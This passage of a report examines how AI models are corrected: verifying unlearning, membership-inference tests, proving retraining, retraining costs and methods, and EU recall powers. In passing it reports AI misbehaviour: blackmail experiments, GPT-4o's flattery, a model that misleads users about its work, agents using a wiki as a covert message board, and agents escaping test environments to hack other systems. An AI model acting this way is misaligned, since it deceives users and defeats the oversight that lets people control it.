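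Starbuck is seeking more than $15 million and a permanent injunction, similar to the Hamburg order, to ensure that Google's AI does not republish any statement about him that the court finds defamatory. His lawyers acknowledge that the case would first need further procedural steps, such as a transfer to Delaware's Court of Chancery, and that any injunction would have to be narrowly tailored to what the court had found false. Google could obey such an order by blocking all 22 statements, but its model could still generate new false statements about him.

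## Can anyone check that a correction worked?

When a developer tells a data protection authority that its chatbot has "forgotten" a woman's phone number, the authority first has to find out which of three things the developer means. If it means that users no longer see the number, the authority can check by asking the chatbot questions. If it means that the model's weights no longer encode the number, the authority needs access to the model's internal calculations. If it means that the model was retrained without the pages that contained the number, the authority needs evidence of what happened months earlier on the developer's own computers.

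Experts at a meeting summarised by Gray and Smith wanted each test to match its goal. A search for word-for-word copying suits a copyright complaint, but it can miss a fact about a person that the model now phrases differently. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, adds that the honesty of companies offering unlearning is often open to question.

### What a clean test result proves

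Suppose the authority sends the chatbot 3,000 prompts about the woman, and no answer contains her number. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 independent attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The authority can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million similar queries. The authority would need about 3 million answers without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

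Whether a 0.1% leak rate is low enough depends on how often people ask. If people ask the chatbot about the woman ten times a year, it would leak her number about once a century. But a stalker who sends 1,000 such prompts would have a 63% chance of getting the number at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the queries that matter. Testing three thousand polite questions in English doesn't show how the model will respond to questions in Norwegian, or to a prompt that pastes in the first half of a web page and lets the model continue. Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't help. If many of the prompts are rewordings of one question, they aren't independent, and the true limit is higher than 0.1%. A developer that knows the prompts can also train the model to pass them, as Anthropic's blackmail experiments showed.

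An authority that can see the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of even a very unlikely answer directly, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues did with books. This avoids having to count answers, but the authority still has to think of the right prompt.

### Testing for a record in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models usually predict text they have trained on slightly better than new text, so the simplest test flags any text on which the model's loss is unusually low. Because some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them, another test compares the loss with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

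Researchers usually score these tests by their AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

The tests score poorly on large language models. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took open models partway through training and compared texts the models had already processed with texts still to come. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups did not differ in any other way. None of the six tests told the groups apart significantly better than guessing on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on models with up to 32 billion weights, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. The compression test, one of the 18, scored only 0.59 on pretraining text, where most memorised phone numbers would be.

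Earlier results looked better because the comparisons were flawed. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite a simple program that used only the words in the articles, without using the model at all. It identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, because it had learned to recognise which period an article came from.

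More computing power helps only a little. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models. Their test checks whether the suspect model more closely resembles comparison models trained with the text or those trained without it. Under normal training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion weights. Most of their tests used 128 comparison models, which no regulator could afford at the size of a commercial chatbot. They also found no correlation between how easily the test detected a text and how easily they could extract it from the model. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that nobody can extract the woman's number.

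A positive result can also be challenged. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag unseen records that merely resemble a training record. A developer could use these errors in court to discredit an auditor. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such evidence is unsound for any commercial model because nobody can work out how often the test would wrongly indicate that a text was used in training. Measuring that error rate would require training the model again without the text, probably many times.

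*Excess Separability* (2026) explains that a large collection is easier to test than a single record because many weak signals add up. This may help a newspaper with a million articles, but not the woman with one phone number. Zhang, Das and colleagues object to a common version of the test even for the newspaper, in which published articles are compared with unpublished drafts. People quote and discuss published articles, so a model can learn their contents without training on the articles themselves.

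### Planted records

People can get much better evidence if they prepare before publishing. In an example from Zhang, Das and colleagues, a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article. An auditor later ranks all one billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to them. If the model has not learned the chosen number, that number is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so the risk of a false accusation based on a top-1,000 rank is at most one in a million. The test does not require retraining a model.

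The same ranking can test a correction. If the number stays near the top, the correction has failed. If it drops to an ordinary position, the developer may have removed the article or only suppressed the number.

Models often don't learn planted text well enough for this to work. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted invented sentences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on those books. Medium-length sentences were undetectable even after 100 repetitions. Longer ones repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75. Developers also routinely delete duplicates from their training data, which would remove many of these copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) avoids this problem by changing 4 tokens in each 100-token copy, which lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87.

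*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.892 on models with up to 7 billion weights. Its best type of pattern identified 58.7% of the models trained on planted material and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. But models of every size passed its detection threshold only when the planted material made up at least 1% of the training data. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, 1% would be 330 billion tokens.

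Planting altered records also doesn't help someone whose data is already in a model. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) criticises existing verification schemes for requiring these records before training, and most of the schemes for covering only a small group chosen in advance.

### The same weights, with or without the record

Even full access to the weights might not show whether a developer has removed a record. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) starts from the way training software updates a model. The software takes a small batch of documents, works out how each would change the weights, and applies the average. If two documents would change a weight by 2 and 4, the software changes it by 3. Two other documents that would change it by 1 and 5 also give 3, so nobody can tell from the new weight which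 pair the software used.

Thudi and colleagues prove that a developer who can use very large batches and draw on unlimited similar data can find substitutes for the disputed documents that lead to almost exactly the same weights. Training with or without the woman's page could then produce the same file. They compare this to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends own identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick was used.

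"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that a developer can't prove unlearning by presenting its model's weights, however closely they resemble a retrained model's. The developer can only show that it followed a particular procedure, which an auditor has to check. This applies even to methods with an (ε, δ) guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the developer ran the method.

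The argument is about what a developer can prove, and it doesn't make every explanation equally plausible. If a model readily outputs a private phone number next to the right name, an authority need not believe that the model was never trained on it. Inspecting the weights can therefore expose a failed correction, though it can't prove that a correction worked. The experiment was also very small and used a simple network that reads handwritten digits.

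### Passing the check without forgetting

Checking the procedure can also fail. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, studied two kinds of check. In one, data owners plant records and test whether the model still reacts to them after unlearning. In the other, a verifier repeats the steps in the developer's record of its retraining. They found that a dishonest developer could pass both while trying to preserve the influence of the deleted data. In tests on small image classifiers, the dishonest developer's model passed the planted-record check almost as often as an honestly retrained one.

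Cheating brought the developer little benefit, however. The method that passed both checks took slightly longer than honest retraining. In the ordinary setting, the resulting model was usually about as accurate on the deleted images as the honestly retrained one, so it can't have kept much useful information about them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report a larger benefit when the deleted data came mostly from certain categories. They also tried a method that needed less computation because it avoided retraining, but it failed the check that used planted records.

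A regulator should therefore not treat a passed check as proof. But the experiments don't show that a developer could save money by deceiving a careful verifier, and nobody has shown that the method works on a large language model.

### How would anyone know that a developer retrained?

Retraining is supposed to guarantee that the data is removed, but an outsider sees only a new model. Its different weights don't prove removal, because they would differ even if the developer had used exactly the same documents. If the chatbot no longer gives out the woman's phone number, a filter could be blocking it.

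One solution is a training log that records the weights at each step and the documents used to reach the next. A verifier can repeat any step and compare the results. Different computers round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a forger could try to substitute a document without exceeding that tolerance. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing forgeries left errors often several orders of magnitude larger than normal rounding noise, so a careful verifier would notice them. Repeating steps doesn't catch the method that passed both of Zhang, Chen and colleagues' checks, because that method really performs every step in its log.

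Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a theoretical reason why forging is hard. Let ε now be the discrepancy that the verifier tolerates and d the number of values that describe a data point. Under certain conditions, the share of possible data points that could replace a given one shrinks in proportion to

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r is a smaller number that depends on the model. For linear regression, a very simple kind of model, r is 2. If ε is 0.01 and d is 12, the result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. A forger can search for such points deliberately, but Dixit and colleagues expect them to look unusual enough for statistical tests to catch.

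Scale is a bigger obstacle. Storing 1,000 copies of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model in a log, at about 800 gigabytes each, would take about 800 terabytes. Checking only a sample of steps saves computing time but can easily miss a single record. If a developer forged one of a million steps, a verifier who repeated 1,000 randomly chosen steps would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

The log must also go back to the random starting weights. If a developer builds its new model on an old one, even a perfect log of the recent training doesn't show what the old model had already learned. One expert at Gray and Smith's meeting said that developers may increasingly update a base model instead of training a new one from scratch.

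A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a developer show that it ran a stated computation on a particular dataset without revealing the dataset. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this method to unlearning and adds defences against two known ways of forging logs. Other researchers have used trusted hardware, meaning processors that can produce evidence of which program they ran. As of December 2026, no developer of a large commercial language model appears to have published either kind of proof for a full training run. Such a proof would cover only the records that the developer knew it had to leave out. If the woman's number was on another page that nobody had found, the proof would be valid even though the number was still in the training data.

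Searching the training data is more practical. Shi and colleagues built a searchable index of everything used to train the OLMo 2 models, the largest of which has 32 billion weights. They then searched it for matching sequences of 13 tokens, and an auditor could search for a phone number in much the same way. But Shi and colleagues name only OLMo 2 and its successor, OLMo 3, as giving the public complete access to the data from all stages of training. A commercial developer could give an auditor confidential access, but the auditor would still need a log or a proof to know that this was the data the developer used.

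An auditor with access to the weights can briefly retrain the model and see whether supposedly forgotten facts return, as Deeb and Roger did with an open-weight model. This is probably the best available test for hidden knowledge, but it can't identify the documents a developer used.

Regulators have relied on legal pressure. The FTC required Everalbum to confirm in a sworn statement that it had destroyed its models. Such a statement gives the people who sign it a reason to be careful, and a former employee who knows it is false can contradict it, but it is not technical proof that the models were destroyed.

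### How checking can expose the deleted person

An auditor might check a correction by comparing the model before and after it, but attackers can use the same comparison to work out what the developer removed. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of ten employees as €41,000. One of them objects to being included, so the company publishes a new average of €40,000 for the other nine. Someone with only one of these averages would learn little about that person's salary, but someone with both can subtract the new total of €360,000 from the old total of €410,000 and find that it is €50,000.

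Models can leak information in a similar way. Grasshoff and colleagues cite research in which access to the model from both before and after a deletion made membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data) more successful. They also cite work in which attackers reconstructed the deleted data with high confidence, though that work used simple models. With a large language model, the random differences between two training runs would probably hide the effect of one record, but a small targeted change to existing weights hides it less well.

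An authority can reduce the risk by keeping the comparison confidential and having the developer withdraw the old version when it releases the new one. Handling many requests together also makes it harder to tell whose data caused which change. None of this works well for open-weight models, because people who downloaded the old version can still compare it with the new one.

### What Article 11 does to audits

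To check whether a model still contains someone's data, an auditor needs to know what to look for. But under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller, such as a model developer, that no longer needs to identify people for its own purposes doesn't have to keep, obtain or process extra information just to comply with the regulation. If the controller can show that it can't identify a person, the rights to correction and erasure don't apply unless that person provides information that makes it possible to identify them.

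Grasshoff and colleagues describe the article as a prohibition, but under its wording the controller is merely not obliged to do this. A developer may therefore still run an audit if it has a legal basis for processing the data. Their concern is still reasonable, because searching a model for one person's data can reveal other people's, and requiring a developer without the training data to attack its own model would be hard to reconcile with a rule meant to limit data collection.

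The woman can get past Article 11 by giving the developer her number and the prompt that produced it, but someone then has to keep the number for as long as they want to repeat the test.

Article 11 also affects the evidence for retraining. To confirm that a developer removed the woman's page, an auditor would ideally compare the old training data with the new, but the developer may have lawfully deleted the old data. Article 58 lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for an investigation, but they can't obtain records that no longer exist. If lawmakers want retraining to be verifiable, they will have to require developers to keep such records for a fixed period, even though the records may contain data that people have asked developers to erase.

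## What retraining costs and whether it cures the harm

Retraining one of the largest language models takes months and costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. If the developer can find every document that caused a harm, retraining without them guarantees that the new model has not learned from them, which changing the old weights can't guarantee. If the harm came from somewhere else, the new model may well have the same fault.

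### The price of one training run

Developers estimate the computing for a training run with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. To predict the next token, a model performs two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, counts operations this way. It leaves out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, because attention typically takes less than a tenth of the total.

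Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, to check the formula. The model has 405 billion weights, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same total. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 graphics processors, each performing about 400 trillion operations a second, or about 41% of its theoretical maximum. At that speed, the run would need about 26 million processor hours. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists Meta's own figure of 30.84 million. Later training stages and breakdowns probably explain the difference. Faulty processors alone interrupted the run 148 times in the period Meta analysed. With all 16,384 processors working, 30.84 million processor hours would take 78 days.

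Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that a comparable processor costs between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. At those prices, training Llama 3.1 405B again would cost between $46 million and $93 million.

The formula needs adjusting for a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only the weights in use. DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture of experts, so an estimate based on all 1.6 trillion weights of its larger version would be many times too high.

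Newer models cost more to train. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100 hours, eight times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and cost $490 million. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on vague public statements by xAI. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, reports that the most expensive known training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. In 2024 Epoch AI predicted that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

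Training runs for leading language models are also getting longer, by about 40% a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, because a developer that started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer run. On current trends, leading models will reach that length in about 2027. The GDPR gives a developer at most three months to answer a complex request, a third of the time such a run would take.

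The largest companies can afford to retrain a model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. A training run that cost as much as Grok 4's would use four and a half days of that spending. Such a company can still argue that the expense is out of proportion to one person's complaint, and that processors used to retrain an old model are not available for a new one.

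### What a developer has to repeat

The final training run costs much less than developing a model from scratch. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments, generated training data and unreleased models. A developer that retrains a model already knows which methods work and can skip most of this, so a regulator should be suspicious if a company quotes its whole development budget as the cost of retraining.

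The developer has to repeat post-training because the original round adjusted weights that are now being discarded. Llama 3's post-training involved several rounds of fine-tuning on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. A developer can reuse many of these examples, but it must check that any generated by the old model don't contain the material it is trying to remove. Reinforcement learning also uses processors less efficiently than pretraining, so each operation costs more.

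The developer must then repeat its safety tests. Even two models trained on the same data differ, so the old model's results are weak evidence about the new one. Developers seldom publish what these tests cost. Epoch AI found in its 2024 analysis that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models. Retraining should need fewer staff than the original development, but an estimate that counts only computing will still be too low.

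Retraining one model may not correct others that were trained with its help. Meta used its 405-billion-weight model to improve the smaller Llama models during post-training, so retraining the large model would not remove anything the small ones had learned from the old version. Grasshoff and colleagues describe a related problem with models that a company keeps updating, where each version depends on the data behind all the earlier ones. To remove a document from such a series, a developer has to go back to the last version that had not learned from it and redo every later update.

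At $2 per GPU-hour, retraining Llama 3.1 405B costs about $62 million, or $1,240 per erasure request if the developer handles 50,000 requests together. For a model as expensive to train as Grok 4, the cost would be $9,800 per request. If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, as CNIL assumes with its periodic batches, the only extra cost is finding the documents and leaving them out. Most of the expense therefore comes from retraining early, and a rule could reserve early retraining for people who can't safely wait.

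### Splitting the data in advance

A developer can make later deletions cheaper by dividing its training data before it starts. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed the best-known way to do this. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Divide the data at random into equal parts called shards, with each document in only one shard.
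2. Train a separate model on each shard, and let nothing pass between the models.
3. Within a shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. When a user asks something, put the question to every model and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the copy saved before training reached the document's slice of that shard. The other models were never trained on the document, so the unlearning is exact.

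The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Suppose there are S shards and K requests, each equally likely to fall in any shard. The probability that a particular shard escapes all of them is (1 − 1/S)ᴷ, so the average share of the data that the developer has to train on again is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

For 20 shards, before any saving from slices, this gives:

| Requests handled together | Shards affected, on average | Cost compared with a full run |
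|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 8 | 40% |
| 30 | 15.7 | 79% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

If the developer handled the 30 requests one at a time, it would retrain a shard 30 times, using as much compute as one and a half full training runs. Slicing reduces the average compute for a single request by up to a third, but in a large batch some request will probably fall in an early slice, which eliminates the saving.

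Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method on classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. With 20 shards and 50 slices, the method handled 8 requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining for a model trained on shopping records, and 18 requests 2.45 times faster for one that read house numbers in photographs. Both models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the method was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. Accuracy, measured by whether the right label was among the top five guesses, fell by 19 percentage points because each of the 20 models had seen too few examples of each category.

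Sharding saves computation only up to about three deletion requests per shard, whatever the size of the dataset. Bourtoule and colleagues expected requests to concern only about one record in a million, but in a collection of ten billion web pages that is 10,000 requests. A developer with 20 shards would save nothing after about the first 60.

Using more shards doesn't solve this for a language model. To handle 50,000 requests with at most half the compute of a full training run, a developer would need about 72,000 shards. Dividing Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens that finely would leave each model with about 216 million, far too few to make a capable chatbot.

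Combining the models' answers is another difficulty. Twenty classifiers can vote on whether a picture shows a cat, but this doesn't work for twenty chatbots because each will write a different paragraph. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) found that majority voting did not fit most of the tasks it studied, including generating data, and had to design replacements. A developer could average the models' probabilities for each next token, but would then have to run all 20 models for every token. Recent work such as *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still applies SISA to image classifiers.

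Web data also doesn't divide neatly by person. If ten pages contain the woman's phone number and the developer distributed them at random, deleting them affects about eight of the 20 shards. The developer could put people who are likely to object together in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warned that this could make the model less fair, because the people who ask for deletion may be those whom a model already treats badly.

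SISA is more promising for fine-tuning. When Bourtoule and colleagues started from a model already trained on ImageNet and split only the data for a new task into ten shards, the loss in top-five accuracy fell to less than one point. A hospital could similarly fine-tune a public language model on its own patients' records, split into shards. It could then remove a patient's data exactly from its own fine-tuning, but not from the public model.

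### What a new model cures

Retraining works best when the harm comes from a document the developer can identify, but the developer has to find every copy. When cleaning the Llama 3 data, Meta removed near-identical documents, lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents, and websites likely to contain a lot of personal data. A line with the woman's number in five otherwise different club newsletters could pass all of these checks. If the developer then deleted only the newsletter she complained about, the new model would still learn her number from the other four.

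Finding every copy in the training data is enough to remove an arbitrary fact such as a phone number, but not a concept such as Spiderman. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that a model learns such a concept from patterns across many documents.

Retraining is nearly useless against fabrication and can make it worse. Kalai and colleagues linked a model's error rate on birthdays to the share of birthdays that appear only once in its training data. Suppose two accurate pages give a mayor's date of birth, and the developer removes one because someone else mentioned on it has asked for erasure. The date now appears only once, so the retrained model is more likely to invent a false one. No one is at fault, and the mayor can't ask for a source page to be corrected because the remaining page is accurate.

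A fault from post-training will probably return if the developer repeats the same post-training, as it would have with GPT-4o's flattery. A new model can also have faults that the old one lacked. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because its behaviour had got worse. Cleaning the training data can also do damage. Meta noticed that its rule against repeated lines removed good text along with cookie warnings, but kept the rule because the model did better overall. These risks are another reason to keep a filter running until the new model has passed its tests, so that someone who needs the woman's number gone this month doesn't have to hope that the new model is better in every other way.

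If the complaint is that a developer used pirated books, training a new model without them comes close to a full remedy for the future, but it doesn't return what the developer has already earned from the old model. The books may also influence the new model indirectly. Meta had Llama 2 judge the quality of web documents, then used those judgements to train the software that selected data for Llama 3. If a developer did this with a model trained on pirated books, the books would have affected which data was selected for the new model, even if that data included none of their text. A court that orders retraining would have to decide whether that matters. For most books, the influence is probably too faint to justify starting again. Training data generated by the old model deserves more suspicion, because it can contain whole passages from the books.

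### Filtering before training

Leaving material out of the first training run is much cheaper than discovering it afterwards. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested this approach by filtering out knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The researchers used a list of suspicious terms to flag training documents, then a classifier to decide which of those to remove. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered data.

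The filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The percentage should be smaller for a larger model, because the filter reads each document once whatever the model's size. For Llama 3.1 405B, 1% of the training compute would cost less than a million dollars.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, while earlier safeguards had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. That still doesn't put the knowledge out of reach. By the same formula as before, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 working at the speed Meta achieved would finish in under nine hours, at a cost of less than $30. The obstacles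 for an attacker are therefore collecting the right text and knowing what to do with it, and a well-informed group could overcome both.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering therefore helps most with open-weight models whose users don't already have that information. A company that offers a chatbot with web search still has to control what the search brings in.

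Filtering also requires the developer to know what to look for. A developer can list terms about pathogens before training, but it can't list every person who will later object to a web page. It can remove whole categories, such as strings that look like private phone numbers, which would have protected the woman without her having to ask. But a general filter for names would remove most text about history and the news.

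### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer that has already trained a model on the wrong material may be able to avoid some of the cost of starting again. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) begins with an experiment that helps explain why unlearning fails. The researchers trained a model that knew something unwanted to imitate another model that had never learned it. The first model came to behave like the second, but a little fine-tuning brought the unwanted knowledge back. They also trained a new model, with random starting weights, to imitate the same answers. This model learned the behaviour without inheriting the old weights, and the unwanted knowledge was harder to bring back.

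Their method, called UNDO, applies this in three steps. The developer uses an ordinary unlearning method to suppress the knowledge, damages a copy of the resulting model with random noise, and trains the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. The damage works roughly like this, leaving out a factor that scales the noise:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × random numbers

If α is 0, nothing changes and the hidden knowledge remains. If α is 1, the copy starts from scratch, and the developer pays for much more training. Between these values, a higher α increases both robustness and cost.

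The strongest version of UNDO made small models forget a language or certain kinds of arithmetic, and these models resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computing as that retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge.

If the same proportions held for Llama 3.1 405B, UNDO would still cost between $28 million and $74 million. The saving in labelling may matter more than that in computing, because having to find every relevant document among trillions of tokens often makes retraining impractical. Developers also routinely distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and could add an unlearning step first at little extra cost.

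However, the method does not offer the kind of guarantee that exact unlearning does. The new model learns from the old one's answers, so if the old model still reveals the woman's phone number in answer to some training prompts, the new one can learn it too. For personal data, a developer would also have to keep her pages out of the distillation text.

### Knowledge in removable weights

Unlearning is difficult because each document can change any of the weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method meant to prevent this. The developer labels some documents, such as those about virology, and reserves part of the model for them. When training on a labelled document, the software blocks changes to chosen weights outside the reserved part. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights, which should remove much of the knowledge.

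Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering when labels are wrong, as some always are. If a filter misses a virology paper, the model trains on the whole paper. With gradient routing, the reserved weights have already become good at predicting text about viruses, so training on an unlabelled virology paper tends to strengthen those weights too. When the developer deletes them, the model loses what it learned from that paper.

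In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version of gradient routing. They trained one model on text in two languages and removed its knowledge of one, and trained another on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. When some labels were wrong, their method removed more of the target knowledge for the same loss of other knowledge than either data filtering or the earlier version. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations.

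A developer could use this to get two models from one training run, a complete one for approved virologists and a reduced one for everyone else. But the models in these experiments had at most a few hundred million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and knowledge may not separate as cleanly in a model that is better at drawing inferences. The developer must also choose the subjects before training. Biology is an obvious choice, but a developer can't feasibly reserve a section of the model for each person on the web.

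*FlexOlmo* (2025) divides a language model by data owner instead of by subject. Each owner trains a module on its own documents, starting from a shared public model, and the developer combines the modules without training them together. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes its module. The largest version has 37 billion weights, so it is a more realistic demonstration than most work on exact unlearning. The method would suit a newspaper that licenses its archive for a few years and wants to be able to withdraw it. But the woman's phone number, scraped from a club newsletter, would most likely be in the shared model, which the developer cannot remove without losing everything built on it.

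## Recalling a model: powers, cases and copies already released

When a fault is too urgent to wait for a correction or a new model, the developer can take the model out of service, voluntarily or on an authority's order. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, this takes hours and stops the harm completely, but users also lose everything useful the model does. A recall doesn't fix the fault, so someone has to decide what must change before the model can return. It also does little about copies that other people already have.

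### What a recall means for software

The idea of a recall comes from physical products. When a manufacturer recalls a toaster, customers return it for a repair, a replacement or a refund. US law requires car makers to offer much the same remedies, but many car recalls now concern software. For these, the manufacturer often sends an update over the internet while the car stays with its owner.

Such a recall is in effect an order to repair, so it depends on somebody knowing how to make the repair. By the end of November 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, and one had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Until a fix exists, a company can only restrict the product or take it off the road. Waymo's service had already been restricted earlier that month, after several of its cars entered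 a construction closure. According to Fortune, California barred its driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

If a chatbot gives out a woman's phone number, the developer can install a filter within days, much as a carmaker can fix some faults with a software update. A model that misleads users about its own work is more like a car with no available fix, because nobody can say when further training will have corrected it. The developer might still restrict such a model, for example by letting it answer questions but not operate other computers. If an authority orders a recall without stating what would end it, the developer doesn't know what to work on, and the recall may last until the authority is pressured into lifting it.

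### What the EU can order

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act separates withdrawal from recall. Withdrawing an AI system means any measure aiming to stop its further supply. Recalling it means any measure aiming to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after other organisations have received it. (The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, usually its developer.)

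Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, whether or not it succeeds. A provider that asked everyone with a copy to delete it could argue that it had carried out a recall, even if nobody complied. The definitions are also written for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, while the European Commission's strongest powers concern the models inside them. The Act doesn't separately define recalling a model. Switching it off on the developer's own servers would surely count, but it is unclear how far the developer must pursue copies elsewhere.

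Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to act on its own initiative if it has reason to think that the system breaks the Act. It must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. The article initially leaves the choice between these measures to the provider and doesn't mention retraining. It doesn't apply yet. A part of the Digital Omnibus that became law in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

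Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce Article 93, which covers general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and test a model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can then require the provider to meet its obligations, reduce risks, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also be fined for giving misleading answers or denying access to the model.

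Before ordering anything, the Commission will normally hold a structured dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A developer would most likely propose a correction at this stage, such as a new filter or further training, and the Commission would keep recall in reserve in case the promise failed.

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand risk reduction only if its tests have raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Oddly, the article doesn't expressly attach that condition to a recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still insist on good evidence, because EU institutions have to act proportionately, but a developer facing a recall would have good reason to contest how much evidence is required.

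The Commission first publicly linked this power to actual incidents on 11 September 2026, just after OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Asked about the incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, though mostly to companies not already in informal contact with it. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

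On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

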